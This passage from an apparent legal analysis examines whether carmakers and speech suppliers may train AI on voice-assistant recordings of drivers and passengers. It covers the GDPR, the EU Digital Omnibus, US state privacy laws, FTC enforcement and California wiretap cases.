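| Safeguards | The company removes account details and deletes the audio early | Her voice and her story could still identify her, and the company could have filtered out her speech |

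Training the car's own recogniser on the driver's request is probably compatible with the original purpose if there are real safeguards. Training a general model on it probably isn't, because its link to that purpose is so weak. Using the friend's remarks seems incompatible in both cases. The Article 6(4) factors overlap a good deal with contextual integrity, but they also include consequences and safeguards from the start.

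A company can try to avoid this test by listing training as one of its purposes when it collects the speech, so that there is no later change of purpose to assess. This is legitimate if the notice is specific and the company has a separate ground for training, but training still isn't part of answering the request. The notice also does little for the friend, who never saw it.

### Health information and voiceprints

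Article 9 bans the use of certain sensitive data, including health data, unless one of its own exceptions applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of them. A company could therefore pass the balancing test for a recording that contains such data and still be unable to use it. For commercial training on private conversations, explicit consent is the realistic exception.

The friend's diagnosis is plainly health data. The driver's request probably is too, even though he isn't ill. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court of Justice held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy count as health data even if the customer might be buying them for someone else. A request for a cancer clinic allows a similar guess about the driver's health. A company could argue that many people visit clinics to work, deliver goods or drive a friend, so the inference is weaker than with medicines.

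A large dataset in which a few recordings contain sensitive remarks is a harder problem. In the Facebook case, the Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data covers a whole set of data if a company collects it together, can't separate the items at that point, and at least one of them is sensitive. An audio track in which one person mentions a diagnosis while another asks for directions fits that description well. If every regulator applied the rule strictly, almost any large collection of natural speech would need explicit consent from everyone recorded in it. This is why companies want the law changed.

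A voiceprint is sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR when a company uses it to identify a person, but a voice recording isn't automatically sensitive. Training a recogniser to turn speech into text doesn't require voiceprints, but recognising the driver by voice does, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers explicit consent the only exception that seems to apply. According to the EDPB, finding the right speaker can mean comparing everyone nearby with the stored voiceprint, so a passenger could undergo biometric identification so that the car can tell she isn't the driver. The EDPB recommends starting this check only when the user asks for it, and keeping voiceprints on the device.

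### What the passengers need to know

When a company collects data directly from a person, Article 13 requires it to inform them at that time. Article 14 applies when the data come from another source. It usually allows the company up to a month to inform people, and makes an exception when doing so would take disproportionate effort.

Article 13 of the GDPR seems to apply to passengers because the car's microphone collects their speech directly from them, though a carmaker would much prefer Article 14. The Court of Justice took the same approach in *Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2025), a case about passengers whom Stockholm ticket inspectors filmed with body cameras. Article 14 would instead apply to a speech supplier that receives the recording from the carmaker and trains its own model.

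The EDPB wants companies to inform registered, unregistered and accidental users, but concedes that this "could be especially difficult to fulfil in practice". It mentions a phone connected to a car, where an assistant that normally picks up one person's voice picks up everyone's. It suggests using visible and audible signals to show when the assistant is listening, and cites the recorded notices that call centres play. A short spoken notice at the start of an open-microphone session would at least let a passenger know that she might want to wait before speaking. A dashboard light shows her that the car is listening, but not that a company may train AI on what she says.

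### Deletion, and models trained unlawfully

Once the assistant has answered, the company should delete the personal data unless it has a valid ground to keep it for a specific purpose. The EDPB considers indefinite storage unlawful even if users can delete their own history. If a reviewer finds a recording from a false activation, the EDPB says the company should delete it immediately and not use it for any purpose.

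This conflicts with Google's practice of using such transcripts to reduce its assistant's accidental activations. Engineers need examples of these errors, but paid volunteers or recorded television could supply many of them, as in the 2020 studies of smart speakers.

If the company has already trained a model without a valid ground, the consequences depend on what the model contains and who uses it. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 covers three situations:

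- The same company trains and uses a model that still contains personal data. Regulators have to judge case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful, as Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains.
- Another company uses such a model. It should have made an appropriate check of whether the developer trained the model lawfully. A carmaker that buys a speech model can't simply rely on the supplier's brochure.
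- The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. If using it then involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use, and the unlawful training doesn't taint it. Proving that a model is anonymous is difficult.

In all three situations, regulators can still fine the company for the original training or order it to erase the unlawfully used data. In serious cases, they can order it to erase the model. The friend would have a stronger claim than a driver who consented and later changed his mind, because the company never had a lawful basis for using her speech.

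### Recent rulings and investigations

The leading decision in favour of AI training without consent is from the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, which in May 2025 refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. In summary proceedings, the court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. It also read Article 9 narrowly for sensitive remarks that end up in a training set without Meta seeking them out. That reading would help a company with the clinic recording.

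That decision is encouraging for AI developers but of limited use to a carmaker. The posts were already public, and Meta had told its users about the training and given them time to object. Speech in a car is private, and passengers get no warning or chance to refuse.

In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it hadn't identified a legal ground for processing personal data. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model. Also in April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating the use of public posts on X to train Grok, the model that Tesla later put in its cars. Authorities in Hamburg and Paris have examined human review of voice assistant recordings.

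Ireland matters because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, with separate sections on legal grounds, the right to object, data minimisation and children. Much of this supervision consists of recommendations to companies, so a lack of published fines doesn't mean regulators have approved a practice.

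### The Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to obtain the data those products generate and to have it sent to another company. It covers voice assistants to the extent that they interact with such a product. It therefore probably covers a command to the car's navigation system, but it doesn't cover a chat about asking for a promotion. It is less clear whether the Act covers the audio itself, because the recitals exclude content that users record or transmit.

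Companies can't use the Data Act as a legal ground for training on personal data, and the GDPR prevails if the two conflict. A driver can't use the Data Act to get a friend's recorded remarks unless there is a GDPR ground for giving them to him. A company needs a contract with the user before it can use non-personal data. The provider of a connected service should also tell buyers before they sign whether it expects to use the data itself, and for what purposes. An auditor can compare that statement with the privacy notice to see whether both mention training.

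### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed easier rules for AI training in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the package would also amend the Data Act. The changes to the GDPR are not yet law. The member states' governments, meeting in the Council, agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the institutions must then negotiate a final text. In October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in the Parliament were still far apart.

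The Council's position has changed since April, when its compromise text rejected the Commission's Article 88c, which would let companies rely on legitimate interests to train AI. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, proved premature. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that similar wording was back by 21 May. The provision is now Article 88bis.

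Commentators disagree about what Article 88bis would do. The Austrian privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would automatically make it lawful to use personal data for AI, which its founder Max Schrems calls "digital expropriation". KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, says the balancing test would remain because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the test. KIberblick's reading seems closer to the text, but noyb has reason to worry that companies and judges would treat a clause written specifically for AI as a sign that the balance should usually favour training.

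The right to object also looks weaker in the Council's position than in the Commission's original proposal. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supports the AI provisions, says the Commission's version included an unconditional right. The Council instead refers to the existing Article 21, which lets a company refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although Germany's reported objections mainly concerned other parts of the package.

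The Council's text would make the biggest difference to how the friend's diagnosis is treated. It allows sensitive data in training material if they are there only incidentally and the company didn't set out to collect them. A supplier that wanted examples of overlapping voices could say that it had no interest in her health. If it found the diagnosis, it would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This gives her some protection, but a supplier that has to act only on what it finds has a reason not to search thoroughly.

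The other disputed point is the definition of personal data, which the Commission wanted to depend more on whether the company holding the data could identify the person. The proposal builds on *EDPS v SRB* (2025), in which the Court of Justice accepted that data without names may not be personal for a recipient who can't reasonably trace them to anyone. noyb's *GDPR Reform Draft Analysis v2* (2025), written about a leaked draft, argued that the change seemed to go further than the judgment. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the Commission's version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council has kept the existing definition.

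A new Article 25a on pseudonymised data keeps part of the idea. According to KIberblick, such data would not count as personal for a third party that can't identify the people they relate to, but the GDPR would always apply to processors. A speech supplier training its own model might claim this exemption for transcripts without account details, but would struggle to claim it for audio.

The Council has also kept Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive. Its list of uses that need no consent includes security, certain audience measurement and services that the user has expressly requested, including their functions, but it does not include AI training. A company might argue that improvement is one of an assistant's functions. Unless that argument succeeds or the Parliament changes the text, the EDPB's objection to taking speech from a car for training without consent would still apply even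 if Article 88bis becomes law.

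## Meeting US state privacy statutes and federal consumer protection law

In the US, a company can generally use personal data it already holds unless some law forbids that use, so it doesn't need a legal ground as it would in Europe. There is no general federal privacy statute. About twenty states have their own, and the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices throughout the country. Whether a company may train AI on the clinic recording therefore depends partly on where the people in the car live. (Laws on wiretapping, voiceprints and children's data apply separately.)

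Most of the state statutes define a "consumer" as a resident of the state, so the driver's friend is a consumer too, even though she has never dealt with the carmaker.

### What Californians can reasonably expect

California has the most detailed rules on reuse. Under section 1798.100(c) of its Civil Code, reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, a company may collect, use, retain and share personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context in which it collected it.

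Section 7002 of the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) explains how to apply this. (CPPA is the formal name of CalPrivacy, the agency that had questioned GM.) The purpose of collection must match what people reasonably expect, which depends on five factors. On the clinic trip, they work out like this:

- The relationship between the person and the business. The driver is deliberately using the assistant, so he expects it to use his words to answer him. His friend and his son have no relationship with the company.
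- The type, nature and amount of information. Someone who shares a contact list to make a call expects the business to use it for that call, and a driver who names a clinic probably thinks the same way. A diagnosis is far more private than a destination.
- The source of the information and the method of collecting it. The driver spoke to the assistant directly. Even so, the CPPA notes that people may not expect a business to use such information for a different product. The friend was talking to him when the microphone picked her up.
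- The clarity and prominence of what the business disclosed. A plain sentence about training on the setup screen would change what the driver expects. "Internal research or product development", somewhere in a long privacy statement, hardly would. His friend saw neither.
- How apparent the involvement of other companies is. A driver who says "Hey Google" knows that Google is involved. He has no reason to know which company supplies the speech recognition behind a carmaker's own brand.

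The company must compare any other disclosed purpose for using the speech with these expectations. The CPPA's example of a strong link between the two is repairing errors in a requested service. Training the car's own recogniser on a clinic name it got wrong comes close to that. Training a general chatbot is closer to the CPPA's example of a weak link, which involves facial recognition and which California cited against GM.

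The company has a counterargument, because another factor under the regulation is whether the new purpose is on the Civil Code's list of business purposes, which includes internal research for technological development. But this is only one factor, so a listed purpose can still be incompatible.

A compatible use must still be necessary and proportionate. That depends on the minimum information the purpose needs, the possible harm to people, and any safeguards against that harm. As an example of harm, the CPPA says precise location can reveal someone's health through visits to a doctor, as it could with the clinic trip. Automatic deletion after a set time counts as a safeguard.

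A company that gives clear notice and deletes the recording early could probably train the car's speech recogniser on the driver's request without asking him. It would probably need his consent to train a general model on the request. It would need his friend's consent to train either model on her remarks.

Law firms differ on how much a company can fix by rewriting its privacy notice. Akin Gump's *California Announces Largest CCPA Penalty to Date* (2026) advises companies to review and update their disclosures before reusing existing datasets for AI. Loeb & Loeb's *Unpacking California's Record CCPA Settlement with GM Over Connected Vehicle Data Sales* warns that a line in a privacy policy may not be enough. The regulation supports this warning, because disclosure is only one of the five factors and the company must consider expectations at the time of collection. California Attorney General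 Rob Bonta went further, saying that "companies can't just hold on to data and use it later for another purpose" (quoted by Hunton). That overstates the rule, because the statute allows compatible purposes.

According to the rules in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*, consent isn't valid if people have to accept an incompatible use of their data to get the service they expected. The business should offer a separate choice for that use, so a single "accept" button covering both navigation and chatbot training wouldn't obtain valid consent.

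### What California lets a speech supplier do

California gives suppliers more freedom than European law does. A service provider may use a client's data internally to build or improve the services it provides to that client, even if their contract doesn't mention this use. In the CPPA's example, an email marketing firm may study how one client's customers respond to messages, then offer its improved service to everyone. However, a provider may not use one client's data to perform services for anyone else.

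By the same reasoning, a speech supplier could train its recogniser on one carmaker's recordings and sell the improved version to every other carmaker. In Europe, this would make the supplier a controller that needs its own legal ground. California's rule still requires the use to be necessary and proportionate, and it is hard to describe training an unrelated chatbot as part of the supplier's service to the carmaker. A carmaker that has promised customers that nobody else will train on their speech should prohibit such training in the supplier's contract and check that the supplier complies. The CPPA warns that a business that never enforces its contracts or audits a supplier might not be able to argue that it had no reason to suspect misuse.

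Another rule may help passengers. A business that acts as a third party and controls collection "on its premises, including in a vehicle" must clearly tell people there what it collects and why, according to Greenberg Traurig. This would fit a taxi or rental car with another company's voice assistant in it. It is less clear whether a privately owned car counts as a business's premises.

### When training requires a risk assessment

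Section 7150 of California's privacy regulations requires a company to conduct a risk assessment before training AI on personal information if it intends the system to make significant decisions about people, such as hiring or lending decisions, without real human involvement. An assessment is also required if the system will recognise faces or emotions, verify identity, or profile people by physical traits, including their tone of voice. A model that only turns speech into text does none of these things, but one that recognises the driver or detects stress in their voice would need an assessment.

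A company also needs an assessment before it sells personal information or processes sensitive information, which includes precise location, information "collected and analyzed" about someone's health, and information about anyone it knows to be under 16. The company could argue that it never analysed the friend's diagnosis as health information. But if it had stored the car's coordinates at the clinic with the recording, it would find it much harder to argue that it processed no sensitive information.

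The right to limit the use of sensitive information probably won't prevent the training. It doesn't apply when a business uses the information to improve its own service or device, if that use is necessary and proportionate. The CPPA's example is a car rental firm that uses customers' driving licences to test its text recognition software.

An auditor should ask for the assessment itself. In it, the company must name a specific purpose, and the CPPA gives "to improve our services" as an example that isn't specific enough. The company must also record how long it will keep the data, roughly how many people the data covers, and which suppliers, or types of suppliers, receive it. Someone with authority over the decision must approve the assessment. If the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits, the stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the processing.

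A company that starts such processing now must complete the assessment first, but one that started before 2026 has until 31 December 2027, so it can truthfully say today that no assessment exists. Companies must send the CPPA a summary of their 2026 and 2027 assessments by 1 April 2028, with a declaration that an executive signs under penalty of perjury. The CPPA or the Attorney General can demand the full reports at any time, and the company must supply them within 30 days.

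### The exemption for internal research

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, in force since 2023, is the model for many other state statutes. Its general rule, which resembles California's, is that without consent a company may process personal data only for purposes reasonably necessary to or compatible with the ones it disclosed.

A later section takes away much of that protection. The Act's obligations don't restrict a company's ability to collect, use or retain data for "internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology". This exemption resembles the product-development exception in the GM orders. A company could rely on it to use the driver's request to train the car's recogniser, even if its notice never mentioned training. It could try the same argument for training a general chatbot, because the exemption doesn't require the new product to be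 connected to the old one.

One could object that building a model for sale is production, not research. The objection has some merit, but the word "develop" in the exemption weakens it. A defender of the exemption could say that engineers need to make products safer without writing to every customer first. That is a good reason to let them fix faults, but Virginia already has a separate exemption for repairing technical errors.

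The research exemption still has limits:

- The research has to be internal. The exemption covers collecting, using and retaining data but doesn't mention disclosing it, so it gives a carmaker little help if it hands recordings to a supplier for the supplier's own products.
- The processing must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the research, and the company has the burden of proving this. As in Europe, it should be able to explain why less intrusive data wouldn't do.
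- Virginia requires consent for sensitive data, including data that reveals a physical or mental health diagnosis. The friend never gave it.

It is unclear whether the exemption overrides the consent rule. Read literally, the exemption lifts all of the Act's obligations, including the duty to get consent for sensitive data. A company could therefore argue that it may train on the friend's diagnosis without asking her. The state would probably answer that training a speech recogniser doesn't require her diagnosis, so using it is neither necessary nor proportionate. Courts have had little chance to settle such questions because only the attorney general can sue under the Act. A cautious company would get her consent or leave her words out of the training data.

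Utah and Iowa let companies process sensitive data without consent, as long as they first give people notice and a chance to opt out.

### Maryland, Oregon and Connecticut

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to companies' processing since April 2026, lets a company collect only the personal data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a product or service requested by the person the data is about. If a driver asks a voice assistant for directions while talking with a friend, the friend has requested nothing, so it is hard to see how a company could justify deliberately collecting her speech.

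Maryland is less strict about reusing ordinary data that a company has already lawfully collected. As in Virginia, the company can use the data for purposes compatible with those it disclosed, or get consent. Training the car's recogniser on a request for a restaurant might be allowed. But processing sensitive data must be strictly necessary to provide or maintain the requested service, even with consent. Training on the friend's diagnosis would almost certainly not meet that standard. A company that trains one model for the whole country would need to filter out health information from Maryland, and might find it easier to do so everywhere.

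Oregon's Consumer Privacy Act originally applied only to businesses above certain sizes, such as those handling the data of 100,000 residents. Since September 2025 it has also applied to every vehicle manufacturer that handles personal data from people's use of their cars. This matters for small carmakers but probably makes no difference to GM or Ford. More usefully, Oregonians can ask a company for a list of the specific third parties to which it has disclosed personal data. A speech supplier that uses the data to train its own products should be on that list, but one that only follows the carmaker's instructions need not be. The Act has a research exemption like Virginia's.

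Since 1 July 2026, Connecticut's privacy law has required the companies it covers to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. General Motors' privacy statement dates from two weeks before the requirement took effect, so customers may want to check whether a later version mentions training.

The new duty could be easy to satisfy without telling people much. A company that trains only a speech recogniser could truthfully answer no, because a recogniser needn't be a large language model. A carmaker might also answer no if its supplier does the training. Drivers wouldn't learn from a yes whether the company had used their own speech, and they wouldn't gain a new right to refuse. Still, it would be much easier to prove that an answer was false than to prove that a company had broken a promise to "improve services" responsibly.

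### Camera rules don't cover the microphone

California also requires a prominent disclosure when a new car has a camera inside. The same law restricts what companies can do with the images and video, and bans using them for advertising. It might cover sound recorded as part of a cabin video, but it doesn't cover an assistant's microphone recording on its own, so a carmaker's compliance with it isn't evidence of how the carmaker handles recorded speech.

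A California law on internet-connected televisions forbids selling recordings of speech that manufacturers collect to improve voice recognition, or using them for advertising. It doesn't forbid using the recordings to improve voice recognition, so a similar law for cars would put few limits on training.

### Changing the policy after recording people

Under federal law, the main question is whether the company kept its word. The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), a post on its technology blog, warns that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts to use people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive*, 2024).

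The FTC's position is that a business that collects data under one set of commitments can't drop them on its own afterwards (Mondaq's *FTC warns about changing terms of service or privacy policy*). About twenty years before it warned AI companies about this in 2024, the FTC charged Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, with changing its privacy policy, without notifying customers or getting their consent, so that it could share their data (Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024)).

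Suppose the carmaker told the driver in 2025 that it deleted recordings after each request, but it actually kept them. In 2026 it changes its privacy notice to allow training. Subject to state law, it can apply the new terms to later recordings if it tells him clearly. It should ask him before training on the clinic recording, which it made under the old promise. An auditor can check this by comparing the dates of the recordings in the training set with saved versions of the notice.

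This doctrine is much weaker against a company that never made a specific promise. If its notice has always allowed "product development", the company can train on old recordings without changing the notice. The FTC would then have to argue that the original notice was misleading or that the training was unfair, and both are harder to prove.

### Ordering a company to delete its model

Deleting data doesn't undo training, so the FTC has also ordered companies to delete models built on data they shouldn't have used. US lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021, for example, the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition, and required the company to delete the resulting models and algorithms.

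Model deletion became a more attractive remedy after the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to recover money in 2021, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026). It is a strong deterrent because a model can be worth far more than the recordings, but it can also be disproportionate. If a few thousand unlawful clips were among the millions used to train a speech recogniser, deleting the whole model would make the assistant worse for every driver. A company that keeps earlier versions, with a record of the data in each, could retrain from one that did not use the unlawful clips.

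### How actively the FTC enforces this in 2026

The FTC still acts against companies that break their privacy promises. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid gave an outside company access to nearly three million users' photos, contrary to its privacy policy and without any contractual limits on their use. That company was Clarifai, an AI company that trained facial recognition models on the photos.

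The settlement required neither payment nor deletion of any data, although the case looked ideal for model deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that, on the same day, Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as "more extreme measures" but kept all options open. They note that deletion had been a common remedy under the previous chair, Lina Khan, in settlements with companies including Weight Watchers and Amazon.

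The case is weaker evidence of a retreat than it first appears, because Clarifai had the models and the FTC hadn't accused it of wrongdoing. Clarifai then deleted the photos and the models anyway, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. That was twelve years after it received the photos, and nobody outside the company seems to know how long it used the models.

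Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* finds that the FTC has become less interested in the use of personal information for model training. Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026) reports that Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in January that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the agency will want evidence of harm to consumers before it calls an AI practice unfair. Evidence that training on speech harms consumers would be hard to find.

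In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for making false claims to customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". A company that actually reused recordings, and said so somewhere in its terms, would be in a different legal position.

The social network X has a petition pending at the FTC, filed on 15 May 2026, to set aside or modify a 2022 privacy order. X argues that the order blocks its AI work, although Grok already trains on US users' posts by default, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). Budington (2026), in *EFF and Allies*, urged the FTC to refuse. The order doesn't concern speech in Teslas, but the FTC's answer could show how much weight it gives to a company's AI plans when they conflict with an existing privacy order.

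For now, a carmaker that breaks a clear promise about recordings risks an FTC case, but probably not the loss of the AI model trained on them. A carmaker with a vague notice faces more risk from California or Maryland than from the FTC.

### Federal measures that could change the state rules

Congress could replace much of this with a single privacy law, but it hasn't passed one. The effect of any such bill on recorded speech would depend mostly on whether it overrides stricter state laws and whether it exempts internal research. A bill that did both would put drivers in California and Maryland under rules similar to Virginia's.

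Attempts to override state law have so far mostly targeted AI statutes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and most of the rules described here are general privacy rules. Connecticut's disclosure about language models is probably the most exposed to a challenge.

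Members of both parties are pushing to restore the FTC's power to recover money for consumers, which Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026) listed in April among the developments to watch. Restoring that power would make it more expensive for companies to break their promises, but it wouldn't change which uses of speech are lawful.

The table gives the position for assistant speech that a company already holds.

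| Law | Default for training | Main duty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Allowed for a disclosed, compatible purpose; otherwise needs consent | Risk assessment for sensitive data or voice profiling | CalPrivacy and the Attorney General |
| Virginia | Probably allowed as internal research | Prove that the use is necessary and proportionate; consent for sensitive data | Attorney General |
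| Maryland | Ordinary data: compatible purpose or consent. Sensitive data: only if strictly necessary for the requested service | Collect only what the requested service needs | Attorney General |
| Oregon | Much as in Virginia, for every carmaker | Name third-party recipients on request | Attorney General |
| Connecticut | Compatible purpose or consent, with a research exemption | State whether personal data trains large language models | Attorney General |
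| Federal | Allowed unless unfair or deceptive | Keep earlier promises, or ask before dropping them | FTC |

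## Consent from passengers, children and bystanders

The driver on the clinic trip accepted the assistant's terms when he set up his account. The microphone also recorded his friend and his son, who never saw those terms. US laws differ on whose consent a company needs to train AI on such a recording. Some require only the account holder's, some require that of one person in each conversation, and some require everyone's. The same recording can therefore comply with a federal statute but violate a California one.

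Relying on the account holder has practical advantages because the company knows who he is and can ask him on a screen, whereas a passenger may get out after ten minutes without leaving contact details. Google partly takes this approach when it tells people to get permission before recording others in a Gemini Live chat. But if the driver forgets to ask, the company still receives the passenger's words.

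An account holder's agreement can decide a case about his own speech, but the friend on the clinic trip has given no such agreement. In September 2026 a judge dismissed a California voiceprint lawsuit against Meta because the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, 2026).

### What device owners think about other people's speech

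In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers about recordings from their own accounts. Almost half didn't know that the companies kept recordings permanently, and very few had ever deleted one. The owners didn't consider their own recordings especially sensitive, but they were more protective of recordings of children and guests. They also strongly opposed letting third parties use their data.

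That finding is awkward for a company that relies on the account holder's consent, because account holders seem to think that guests deserve more protection than account holders do.

For *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) interviewed 17 smart speaker users, who also kept diaries, and 17 non-users. The users rarely used the privacy controls. Schönherr and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that two of the users had monitored other people in the home through the speaker's audio logs. A car's activity history could be used the same way. A driver might give his son's friends a lift and later read what they said in the back, whether or not any company trains on it.

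In *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018), researchers interviewed people about add-on devices that stop a smart speaker from listening. Participants didn't want to give up hands-free use. They believed that privacy violations happen, but were comfortable being overheard because they thought their conversations weren't sensitive. Someone who thinks this way may well be right about their own conversations and still misjudge what a passenger would mind.

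Both interview studies are small. Like the two surveys, by Malkin and colleagues and by Frik and colleagues, they concerned devices in the home. To find out what people expect in cars, a carmaker could play recordings to drivers and their passengers separately and ask which ones the company may keep.

### One party's consent, or everyone's

The federal Wiretap Act generally permits someone to intercept a conversation if one party consents, as Bleicher and Landis explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (2026). A driver talking with a friend is a party to that conversation. If accepting the terms counts as the driver's consent, federal law will usually let the company record the friend, however private the subject.

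His consent covers only conversations he takes part in. If he gets out to pay for parking while a Gemini Live session is still open, and his friend tells the boy why she is going to the clinic, neither of them has consented. Under the Act, the one-party exception also does not apply if the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or tort, and people suing AI companies now rely on this.

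About a dozen states have some form of all-party consent, the rule that everyone in a confidential conversation must agree to its recording. California's Invasion of Privacy Act is the one that AI companies meet most often. Plaintiffs can claim $5,000 per violation without proving that they lost anything. Three of its sections matter for voice assistants:

- Section 631 prohibits unauthorised interception of communications in transit.
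- Section 632 prohibits eavesdropping on or recording a confidential communication without the consent of all parties.
- Section 632.7 prohibits recording certain calls on mobile and cordless phones without the consent of all parties.

Section 632 suits the friend's case best, because telling someone about a biopsy in a closed car is about as confidential as a conversation gets. The company's most promising defense is that the section covers only intentional recording, and the assistant was meant to capture the driver's request. That defense works reasonably well for a few stray words, but less well once the company knows how often its microphones pick up passengers and decides to keep those clips for training.

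If the friend had instead phoned the driver and talked through the car's speakers, section 632.7 could apply. Unlike a passenger, a caller can't see a light on the dashboard.

### When the supplier counts as an eavesdropper

Section 631 concerns third parties who listen to other people's conversations. When a driver speaks to the carmaker's assistant and another firm's software processes the words, that firm might be an eavesdropper, or its software might be a tool that the carmaker is using.

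Courts have addressed this mainly in cases about phone calls. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called businesses' customer service centres sued Google, whose software processed the calls for those businesses. Google argued that it merely provided a tool, like a tape recorder a business might have used itself. On 10 February 2025, according to Goodwin (2025), the court refused to dismiss the case and rejected Google's argument that it hadn't trained its model on the data.

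Judges in California have used two tests to decide whether a supplier is a third party or just an extension of its client. Under the "extension" test, as ZwillGen describes it, a plaintiff must allege that the supplier used the data for its own independent purpose. Under the "capability" test, it is enough that the supplier could have done so. The *Ambriz* court chose the capability test, partly because, as FBT Gibbons explains, it thought it improper to read a requirement of actual use into the whole section. It treated Google as a third party because Google could use the data for its own purpose, "regardless of whether or not it actually did so" (National Law Review).

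A second judge, Susan Illston, adopted the capability test on 11 August 2025 in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes a customer who phoned to order a pizza and alleged that her call, name, address and card details went through ConverseNow's servers. Both judges were deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, so they assumed that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true.

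A good argument for the capability test is that a caller can't see what a supplier does with her words and would need the supplier's training records to prove that it used them. But almost any cloud company could use what passes through its servers, so the test, taken literally, would treat a firm as an eavesdropper even if it has never trained on anything and never intends to. That seems too broad, and a higher court may well narrow the test.

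A supplier that trains its own models on drivers' speech risks being a third party under either test. If it doesn't train on the speech but its contract reserves a right to "product improvement", it avoids that risk only under the extension test. A carmaker should therefore prohibit the training in the contract and also make such training technically difficult, for example by having the supplier delete audio within minutes. Even then, it isn't settled how much a contractual ban counts.

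California's privacy regulations let a service provider use a client's data to improve its service. But if the provider does that with speech, its lawyers may have to explain under the state's wiretap law why it isn't using the conversation for its own purposes.

### Complaints over AI that listens

Two newer lawsuits put AI training at the centre of the claim. Both are still at the stage of allegations.

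In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, the plaintiff called a Chipotle restaurant and SoundHound's voice agent answered. According to Bleicher and Landis, she alleges that the agent transcribed the call, took her name and card number, and kept the information to improve SoundHound's models. She had heard a notice that the call "will be recorded", but argues that she couldn't tell from it that an AI company would receive her words and use them for its own purposes. SoundHound also sells voice assistants to carmakers, who could face the same argument if the message in the car is vague.

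Thompson also quotes SoundHound's privacy policy against it, because the policy describes using conversations to improve the company's services. That description may protect a supplier from claims by customers who accepted the policy, but for someone who never saw it, it is evidence that the supplier had its own use for her speech.

*Chamberlain v. Granola* is closer to the clinic trip. Granola's software takes notes in online meetings by capturing sound from one participant's computer, without adding a visible bot to the call. According to Bleicher and Landis, the plaintiff alleges that on certain plans Granola trains on anonymised meeting data unless the customer opts out. The others in the meeting have no account and so can't opt out, and any notice they get depends on the customer switching it on. His friend in the car is in almost the same position as these participants, with the driver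 in the customer's place.

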